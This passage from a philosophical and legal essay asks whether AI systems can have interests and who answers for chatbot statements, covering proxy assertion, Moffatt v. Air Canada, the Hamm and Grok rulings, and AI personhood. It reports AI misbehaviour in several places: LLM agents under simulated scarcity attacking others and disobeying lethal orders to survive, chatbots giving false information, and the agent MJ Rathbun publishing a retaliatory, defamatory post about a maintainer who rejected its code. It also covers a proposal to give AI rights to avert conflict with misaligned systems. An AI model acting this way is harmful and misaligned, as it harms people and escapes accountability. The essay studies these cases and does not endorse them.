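Other researchers have tried to give a network something to lose by changing how it works. In 2022, Kingson Man, Antonio Damasio and Hartmut Neven built networks that classified pictures of handwritten digits or clothing. What a network perceived could excite or inhibit its neurons and so change its learning rate, which is how much it adjusts after each example. Recognising the pictures correctly helped the network regulate its own learning. An ordinary network that mistakes a 3 for an 8 gets a worse score, but the mistake does not directly damage its ability to learn.

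Networks with this vulnerability adapted better than ordinary ones when Man and colleagues kept changing which labels went with which pictures, and their advantage was greatest when the changes came fastest. The researchers compare the vulnerability to having "skin in the game".

These networks come closer than a threatened chatbot to meeting the interest condition, because a mistake changes how well they work. Whether that is bad for them depends on what an interest is. A network that regulates its own learning rate might have a very simple interest if a functional one is enough, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it has interests if they require feeling. The networks also label pictures without making claims to anyone, and their labels can be right or wrong in the way a thermometer's readings can.

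Later work gave artificial agents more varied needs. Naoto Yoshida and colleagues, for instance, trained simulated animals to keep internal quantities such as energy within a healthy range. The animals learned to look for food and balance one need against another, although the researchers did not reward those behaviours separately.

In 2025, Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami gave language model agents simulated needs. The agents lived on a grid, used energy as they acted and died when it ran out. When food was plentiful, they shared it and reproduced. Under extreme scarcity, some of the strongest models attacked other agents more than 80 per cent of the time. When the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a zone of lethal poison, the share that obeyed fell from 100 to 33 per cent.

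A person who gives up a task to save her life has an interest in living. The agents behaved as if they had this interest too, but their energy was a number that the simulation gave them as text, much like the pain in Keeling's game. When an agent died, the simulation stopped prompting the language model for that agent's moves, and the model's weights did not change.

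## Who answers for what a chatbot says, in theory and in court

A visitor who wastes a morning because a chatbot wrongly told him a museum was open has a complaint, even if the chatbot has no interests and can't be bound by anything. If the chatbot was on the museum's website, he will probably complain to the museum. If it was a general-purpose chatbot, he may not know whether to blame its developer or himself for believing it. Some philosophers think companies assert things through their chatbots, while others think users only pretend that anyone has asserted anything. Löhr thinks the commitment belongs to the chatbot, although nobody can be held to it. Courts have to decide who pays, but they can do that without settling this dispute.

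### Speaking through a proxy

People often assert things through somebody else. In *Proxy Assertion*, Ludwig calls the speaker the proxy, while the principal is the person or group whose assertion it is. In March 2017, Donald Trump accused Barack Obama of tapping his phones. Obama replied through his spokesman, Kevin Lewis, that neither he nor any official in his White House had ever ordered surveillance of a US citizen. The denial Lewis spoke was Obama's, and Obama would have to answer for it if it were false.

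*Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (Nickel 2013) applied this idea to programs such as navigation systems and one that gave doctors a morning report on a baby in intensive care. Unlike a telephone, these programs compose their own messages and adjust them to the evidence. Nickel calls anything that does this, including a human speaker, a "speech actant". He thinks a speech actant can even be insincere in a sense. Suppose a coffee chain pays engineers to make a navigation system misstate the fastest route so that drivers pass its shops. The system gives false directions because the engineers intended it to, not because it is malfunctioning.

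Nickel explains responsibility for a machine's speech with the example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour. In Williams and Bayne's retelling, the daughter speaks to the shopkeeper, but her father is responsible for what she says. With a machine, responsibility similarly lies "either with persons or companies, or with nobody at all", and Nickel thinks law or convention can assign it. A society could therefore decide who answers for what a chatbot says without first finding out who, if anyone, is speaking.

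In *What Might Machines Mean?*, Green and Michel (2022) imagine two police systems. Traffic I photographs speeding cars and sends their drivers letters demanding payment, such as 50 euros for driving at 100 km/h where the limit is 80. RobotCops patrol the hard shoulder, stop drivers, ask about the circumstances and choose between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. Green and Michel think the best explanation of the robots' behaviour would attribute beliefs and objectives to them, though not necessarily conscious ones. They conclude that a RobotCop would perform speech acts on behalf of the police department, as long as it kept within the department's commitments. They doubt that Traffic I would assert anything itself, because it is too simple to have objectives. Still, a driver who gets its letter has been told to pay, and the municipality can't disown the demand because the machine is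 simple. Whether a machine performs a speech act is therefore a separate question from whether its principal is bound.

The condition about the department's commitments needs interpretation. Green and Michel illustrate it with a Missouri tax official who writes to tell a taxpayer that she still owes $198. The tax code already commits the state to demanding that sum, and the official puts the demand into words. But the museum was never committed to opening at ten on Sunday. If a proxy can speak for its principal only by expressing commitments the principal already has, a museum's chatbot doesn't speak for the museum when it gets the opening time wrong, and those are the cases people will complain about. Green and Michel seem to intend something looser, because they also say that an official who faked the figures would have lied on the state's behalf. Perhaps a proxy only needs to keep to the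 subjects it is authorised to speak on.

Under the law of agency, roughly speaking, an employer that led customers to think an employee had the authority to promise refunds may be bound by her promise of one, even if she made it against instructions. A museum that puts a chatbot on its website under the words "Ask us anything" gives visitors a similar impression of the chatbot's authority.

A general-purpose chatbot has no such principal, because nobody has agreed in advance to stand behind whatever it says. Williams and Bayne, following Ori Freiman, point out that an algorithm generates its answers without direct human involvement, whereas a person composed "Please mind the gap" before a station played it. Developers usually tell users to check important answers. The user sometimes becomes the principal by adopting the output. In 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions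 that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. But the visitor who asked about the museum was only the audience and had not adopted the answer.

Even where there is a principal, Butlin and Viebahn see a dilemma for the proxy account, which Williams and Bayne endorse. A thin proxy reads out a script and is only a channel for the principal's assertion, while a thick proxy has some freedom to decide what to say for the principal. Butlin and Viebahn think a thick proxy makes its own assertions about what the principal believes, so it needs the abilities any asserter needs and must be open to sanction. If a chatbot is a thin proxy, the account ignores everything that makes it more than a channel. Arora accepts something like this, since on his account talking clocks and thermometers also produce proxy assertions. If a chatbot is a thick proxy, all the original objections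 to chatbot assertion return.

The dilemma is about what the chatbot does, but a principal can be bound even if its proxy asserts nothing. Someone who signs a blank cheque may have to pay whatever amount another person fills in. The obligation comes from the signature, so it would hold even if the other person chose the amount by rolling dice. Similarly, if the museum's director announced, "We stand behind whatever our chatbot tells you," she would bind the museum to the opening time the chatbot gave, even if no employee had seen it.

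The director might bind the museum to the chatbot's answer without the museum asserting that it opens at ten. Pagin's speaker bound himself to the claim that Socrates never existed without quite making that claim. Similarly, the director has bound the museum to claims whose content she doesn't know. Arguably, the museum presents the opening time as true by letting the answer appear under its own name, as a newspaper does with a news agency's report, but an editor normally reads the report first. The proxy account explains quite well how a chatbot's words can bind a company, but it is less clear that the company has asserted them.

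### Pretending that someone spoke

If Fintan Mallory is right that users only engage in make-believe with a chatbot, no speaker is needed. Philosophers call this kind of pretence prop-oriented, meaning that its purpose is to tell people something about the prop, in this case the chatbot. Kendall Walton's example is the remark that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot. A listener who pretends that Italy is a boot can use the remark to find Crotone on a map.

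Mallory can use this to answer a challenge from Petruzella's *The Inconsistency Critique* (2025). Petruzella observes that people dispute a chatbot's claims, accept its corrections and get annoyed when it is evasive, none of which they do with a thermometer. He argues that this is either a genuine exchange of testimony or an elaborate pretence, and that if it is a pretence, we should ask why we keep it up. A fictionalist can reply that we keep it up because it is useful. Asking "Are you sure?" often produces a better answer, just as picturing Italy as a boot helps people find Crotone.

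Williams and Bayne object that this view puts chatbots on the same level as pocket calculators. They also question Mallory's suggestion that we can learn about a chatbot's internal workings through the pretence, as we learn from a scientific model about what it represents. If every scientific model is a fiction in this sense, then calling chatbots fictional speakers no longer distinguishes them from much else that we take seriously.

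It is also doubtful that users are pretending. A child who pretends a cardboard box is a fire engine wouldn't rely on it in a real fire, but the visitor relied on the chatbot's answer to plan his Sunday. Mallory can say that people may take part in make-believe without noticing, but then his view is hard to distinguish from the view that they are mistaken.

If Mallory is right, the visitor can't complain that anyone lied to him or broke their word, except within the game. He might still complain about whoever supplied the chatbot. A company that sells a chatbot as a source of information knows that people will act on its answers, and it can be at fault for selling something unreliable whether or not the answers are assertions.

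### Löhr's gap

Löhr accepts the proxy account for simple transactions. If a customer orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the customer an apology. He rejects the account for assistants that keep learning after they are sold. His example is an imaginary Alexa 2.0, which has a warning in its manual that it may need a year to adapt to its owner. The owner tells it to turn the oven on at six and comes home to cold food. It also tells him that the sun is shining when it isn't, and promises to buy a new product when it is released but never does.

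Amazon's technicians can find nothing wrong with the Alexa device, because making mistakes is part of how it learns, and they can't see why it failed to buy the product. Löhr concludes that Amazon does not answer for these utterances. If the errors continued long after Alexa should have learned better, Amazon would answer for having sold a defective product, but not for the utterances themselves. The argument extends one that Andreas Matthias made in 2004 about a self-adjusting lift that leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor. Matthias thought the manufacturer could neither predict nor control what the lift did, because the lift had changed its own settings.

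Löhr thinks that speech differs from lifts and self-driving cars because its commitments are owed to particular people, whereas a drunk driver who injures someone answers to the whole community. Critics of the idea of responsibility gaps, such as Daniel Tigard, say that a crash involving a self-driving car may be an accident for which nobody has to answer. Löhr thinks we can't dismiss Alexa's broken promise in this way, because we can describe a conversation with Alexa only with words such as "state" and "promise", which imply that someone is committed.

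Löhr faces a dilemma. Either chatbots do not speak at all, or we must broaden our concept of responsibility so that chatbots themselves can be responsible for what they say. If they do not speak, we are fundamentally mistaken about what they do, we have no words to describe it, and companies are using them to mislead us. He therefore prefers to broaden the concept of responsibility.

The first option seems easier to accept than he suggests. A driver can say that her satnav told her to turn left without implying that it owes her anything, and if someone asks whether it really told her, she can say that it displayed an arrow. People already have plenty of words for what machines produce. Löhr also concedes in a footnote that an utterance may count as a promise even if it has none of the usual normative consequences. This allows a third option, in which Alexa makes a promise that binds nobody.

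It is also unclear whether Alexa's learning is what frees Amazon from responsibility. If the manual had guaranteed accurate answers from the first day, Amazon would have to answer for the remark about the sun, even though its engineers would have no more control over Alexa. In Löhr's version, Amazon escapes responsibility because it warned the buyer, who accepted the risk. If so, the gap in responsibility is partly the result of a contract, and a different contract or a new law could close it.

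Löhr can reply that money from Amazon would not settle the owner's complaint against Alexa, but it is unclear what would. If broadened responsibility means only that the owner may correct Alexa and expect an explanation and better behaviour, some assistants may already meet the requirement to some degree. If it means that Alexa must make up for the cold dinner, Alexa needs some means of doing so.

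Sparrow (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, draws on Brandom to argue that if machines can't be held responsible, this bears on when their outputs can be reasons for belief. A visitor who got the opening time from a museum clerk can refer doubters to her, but if he got it from a chatbot that can't be held responsible, he has nobody to refer them to. He can still say that the chatbot is usually right, but he is then using it like a thermometer and has to defend its reliability himself.

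### The airline and the clinic

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Its answer linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused.

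Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this suggested that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was less accurate than another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about $650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

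The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, went further on 12 May 2026, when it ordered a cosmetic surgery clinic to stop making false claims about its doctors' qualifications. The clinic's website chatbot, which answered questions and booked appointments, had described its two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery and in aesthetic medicine, titles that neither doctor held (Eckert, 2026, *Liability for AI*). The clinic had shut the chatbot down but would not give a formal undertaking to stop making such claims. The court held that the chatbot was part of the clinic's own business organisation, not a third party, and that the clinic would be responsible even if the chatbot had learned only from accurate data.

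The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the question was new. In early June, Eckert described the judgment as not yet final. The law firm DLA Piper wrote in *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), published on 15 June, that the case was still on appeal.

Both rulings held the business that used the chatbot responsible, but on different grounds. Moffatt won because Air Canada had been careless, so a more careful airline might have had a defence. The clinic lost regardless of how carefully anyone had prepared the chatbot. Moffatt was the person the chatbot had misled, so the airline answered to the person to whom, on Löhr's account, an assertion is owed. The claimant in Hamm was instead a consumer organisation seeking to protect the public.

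The rulings do not show who, in the philosophical sense, asserted the false statements. The tribunal's finding of negligent misrepresentation treats the chatbot's words as Air Canada's, which fits the proxy account. The finding would fit equally well if nobody had asserted anything and the airline had carelessly published a misleading text, or if the chatbot had asserted something for which the airline must pay. The law often holds one party liable for a loss that another caused. In many countries, the owner of a dog that bites a stranger has to pay even if the owner did nothing wrong. Commentators even describe the German result differently. Eckert says that the company is responsible, while DLA Piper says that the two doctors are.

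Air Canada's defence also shows why a philosophical claim about chatbots should not settle who pays. If a company could clear itself by saying that the chatbot is the real speaker, any business could escape liability for its claims by having software make them. A 2025 California law, AB 316, blocks a similar defence. According to DLA Piper, it bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still argue about causation, what they could have foreseen, and whether someone else was partly at fault.

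In January 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, opened a consultation on a draft statement about liability for AI harms. The draft considers what claims an injured person might have and against whom (Young 2026, *When chatbots mislead*). It starts from the position that AI has no legal personality, so an AI system cannot itself be liable.

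Young discusses misrepresentation, a false statement by one party, or by its agent, that leads another party to make a contract. The traditional rules assume that a human being intended something. A misrepresentation is fraudulent, for instance, only if someone knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true, and perhaps nobody at a company knew what its chatbot was saying. But English law can also let a customer out of a contract because of an innocent misrepresentation, which requires no guilty state of mind. A court would still have to treat the chatbot's sentence as the company's statement. It could do so because the company put the chatbot on its own website, as the Canadian tribunal reasoned.

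### False statements about people

Defamation cases bear more directly on whether a chatbot asserts anything, because courts consider whether readers would take the words as a statement of fact. In 2023, ChatGPT generated a false claim for a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company, partly because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. The journalist had received warnings about ChatGPT's limitations, knew that its answers were sometimes made up, and soon established that the story was false. The court also found that Walters had not shown negligence or any damage.

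The Hamburg Regional Court reached a different result in September 2025, when it issued a preliminary injunction against Elon Musk's company xAI over a post by its chatbot, Grok. Grok had posted on the social network X that taxpayers' money funded the German campaign group Campact. The post was public and came from Grok's own account, whereas the only person to read ChatGPT's story about Walters was a journalist who didn't believe it.

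The Georgia court's reasoning concerns what a reader would think in certain circumstances, and it would apply even if a person had written the words. It doesn't imply that ChatGPT never asserts anything. A general warning doesn't always stop the statements that follow it from being assertions. A newspaper that printed "Some of our stories may be false" at the top of every page would still be asserting what it printed, although readers would have a reason to check it.

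In these cases the claimant at least knew which company to sue. It was much less obvious who had to answer for an attack on a software developer that appeared online in February 2026. *The bot that bit back* (2026), a post from HIIG, a Berlin research institute for internet and society, recounts the incident. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who reviews contributions to matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. He rejected some code from an AI agent called "MJ Rathbun". The agent ran on OpenClaw, a platform on which users give agents a personality and goals and let them work across the internet with little supervision. The agent gathered public information about Shambaugh and published a blog post that portrayed him as insecure and afraid of competition.

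Shambaugh had rejected the code because a new rule required every contribution to have a human contact who could take responsibility for it. The post had no such contact either. Those who might answer for it included whoever had set the agent running, the company that trained its model and the people who built OpenClaw, but as far as anyone could tell, none of them had decided what the post should say. Suppose the person who had set the agent running said she had only told it to contribute useful code. A court might still hold her liable for running it without supervision, but it would be hard, on the proxy account, to treat the attack as her assertion, because nothing in her instructions authorised the agent to speak about Shambaugh.

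HIIG distinguishes responsibility for the content of a harmful statement from responsibility for creating or running a system that can produce one, and suggests that the second may suit such cases better. If nobody chose the words, we can still ask who was careless. But someone defamed by a newspaper usually wants a retraction as well as money. A person who only created or ran the system can take the post down and say that it was false, but that isn't quite a retraction, because she never made the claim.

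The attack could still do harm without a speaker, because search engines indexed it and journalists wrote about it. HIIG notes that readers may find a text more objective if it has no identifiable author with interests. The matplotlib rule, which bars contributions from agents with no responsible human behind them, prevents a similar problem where somebody controls access, but nobody controlled access to the blog.

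### Making the system itself pay

Some people have proposed giving AI systems funds or a legal status of their own, so that the systems could answer for what they do. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance for robots, compensation funds and, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. The following year, more than 150 experts signed an open letter opposing that status.

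In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Joel Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer for practical reasons. They argue that societies can give an AI system some of these and not others. A system might be able to make contracts and be sanctioned without having a right to vote or any protection from deletion. They think societies don't have to decide first whether the system is conscious.

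Admiralty law already does something similar with ships. If a ship damages a harbour and its owner is abroad, a court can in many cases have the ship seized and sold to pay the claim. In 1827 the US Supreme Court described a captured ship as the offender. A ship can't suffer from a penalty, but treating it as a defendant gave claimants property they could claim against. The law could similarly require an agent like MJ Rathbun to deposit a bond before publishing anything. Shambaugh could then have claimed against the bond without finding out who had started the agent.

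Suppose an agent with a $5,000 bond causes $20,000 of damage. If the person who runs it is also liable, the victim can recover $5,000 quickly and sue for the rest. If the agent is legally a separate person and only its bond can be claimed, the victim loses $15,000 and the person who profited from the agent doesn't have to pay it. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised this objection to legal personhood for machines in 2017, warning that people would use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability. The objection to Air Canada's defence is much the same. Companies also limit their owners' liability, but courts can sometimes hold the owners liable anyway, and directors can be disqualified or imprisoned.

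In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein give a different reason for granting AI systems legal rights. They worry that advanced systems whose goals conflict with ours, and the people who could switch them off, would each have reason to attack first. They argue that if the systems could own property, make contracts and sue over wrongs, both sides would gain more from continuing to trade than from fighting. Their argument resembles Schelling's point that being open to lawsuits is a privilege, because it lets others rely on your promises. A system that could lose its property for breaking a contract could make credible promises of its own.

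Salib and Goldstein's proposal assumes that the systems have goals that property would help them achieve. If they had no such goals, the threat of losing property would not deter them, and people would still depend on how developers had trained the systems. Systems that did have such goals might use their wealth to gain power over people. Fining a present chatbot would be pointless because it has nothing to spend money on, but this is no objection to Salib and Goldstein, who are thinking of future systems.

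These schemes would impose sanctions in different senses of the word.

| Response to a false statement | What changes | Sense of "sanction" |
|---|---|---|
| A victim collects from a bond that the operator posted | The operator has less money | Harm to the operator, and to the system only if it has interests that the money served |
| An insurer raises its premium | The operator pays more, and may retrain the system | Reinforcement, if retraining follows |
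| A court takes money that the system earned and uses for its own tasks | The system can do less of what it was trying to do | Thwarted preference, and harm if it has interests |
| A public register bars the system from making contracts or giving advice | Others may no longer rely on its word in those matters | Changed standing |

None of these responses would cause the system pain unless it could already feel pain. A bank account also wouldn't give the system interests of the kind that Butlin and Viebahn require. When a court takes money from a trust fund, the loss harms the people the fund supports, but not the fund itself. The third response comes closest to meeting their condition because it would disrupt the system's own activity, but that matters only if frustrating a system's goals can be bad for it.

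A public register would fit Brandom's account better. By allowing the system to make contracts, it would give the system a standing it could lose. Striking it off would be an internal sanction, like a ban from the village festival, and would take away that right whether or not the system cared. But the register would not make the system able to keep score, so Brandom would still ask whether it could recognise what it had committed itself to.

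All of these schemes need a way to identify which system did wrong. Unlike a struck-off doctor, an agent can be copied and registered under a new name in minutes. A register could attach the penalty to the weights, but thousands of agents with different instructions may share them, and most will have had nothing to do with the false statement. It could instead attach the penalty to an account or to the cryptographic key an agent uses to sign its messages. Opening another account would then have to be expensive or require a named person, in which case the register would depend on a human being who can be found.
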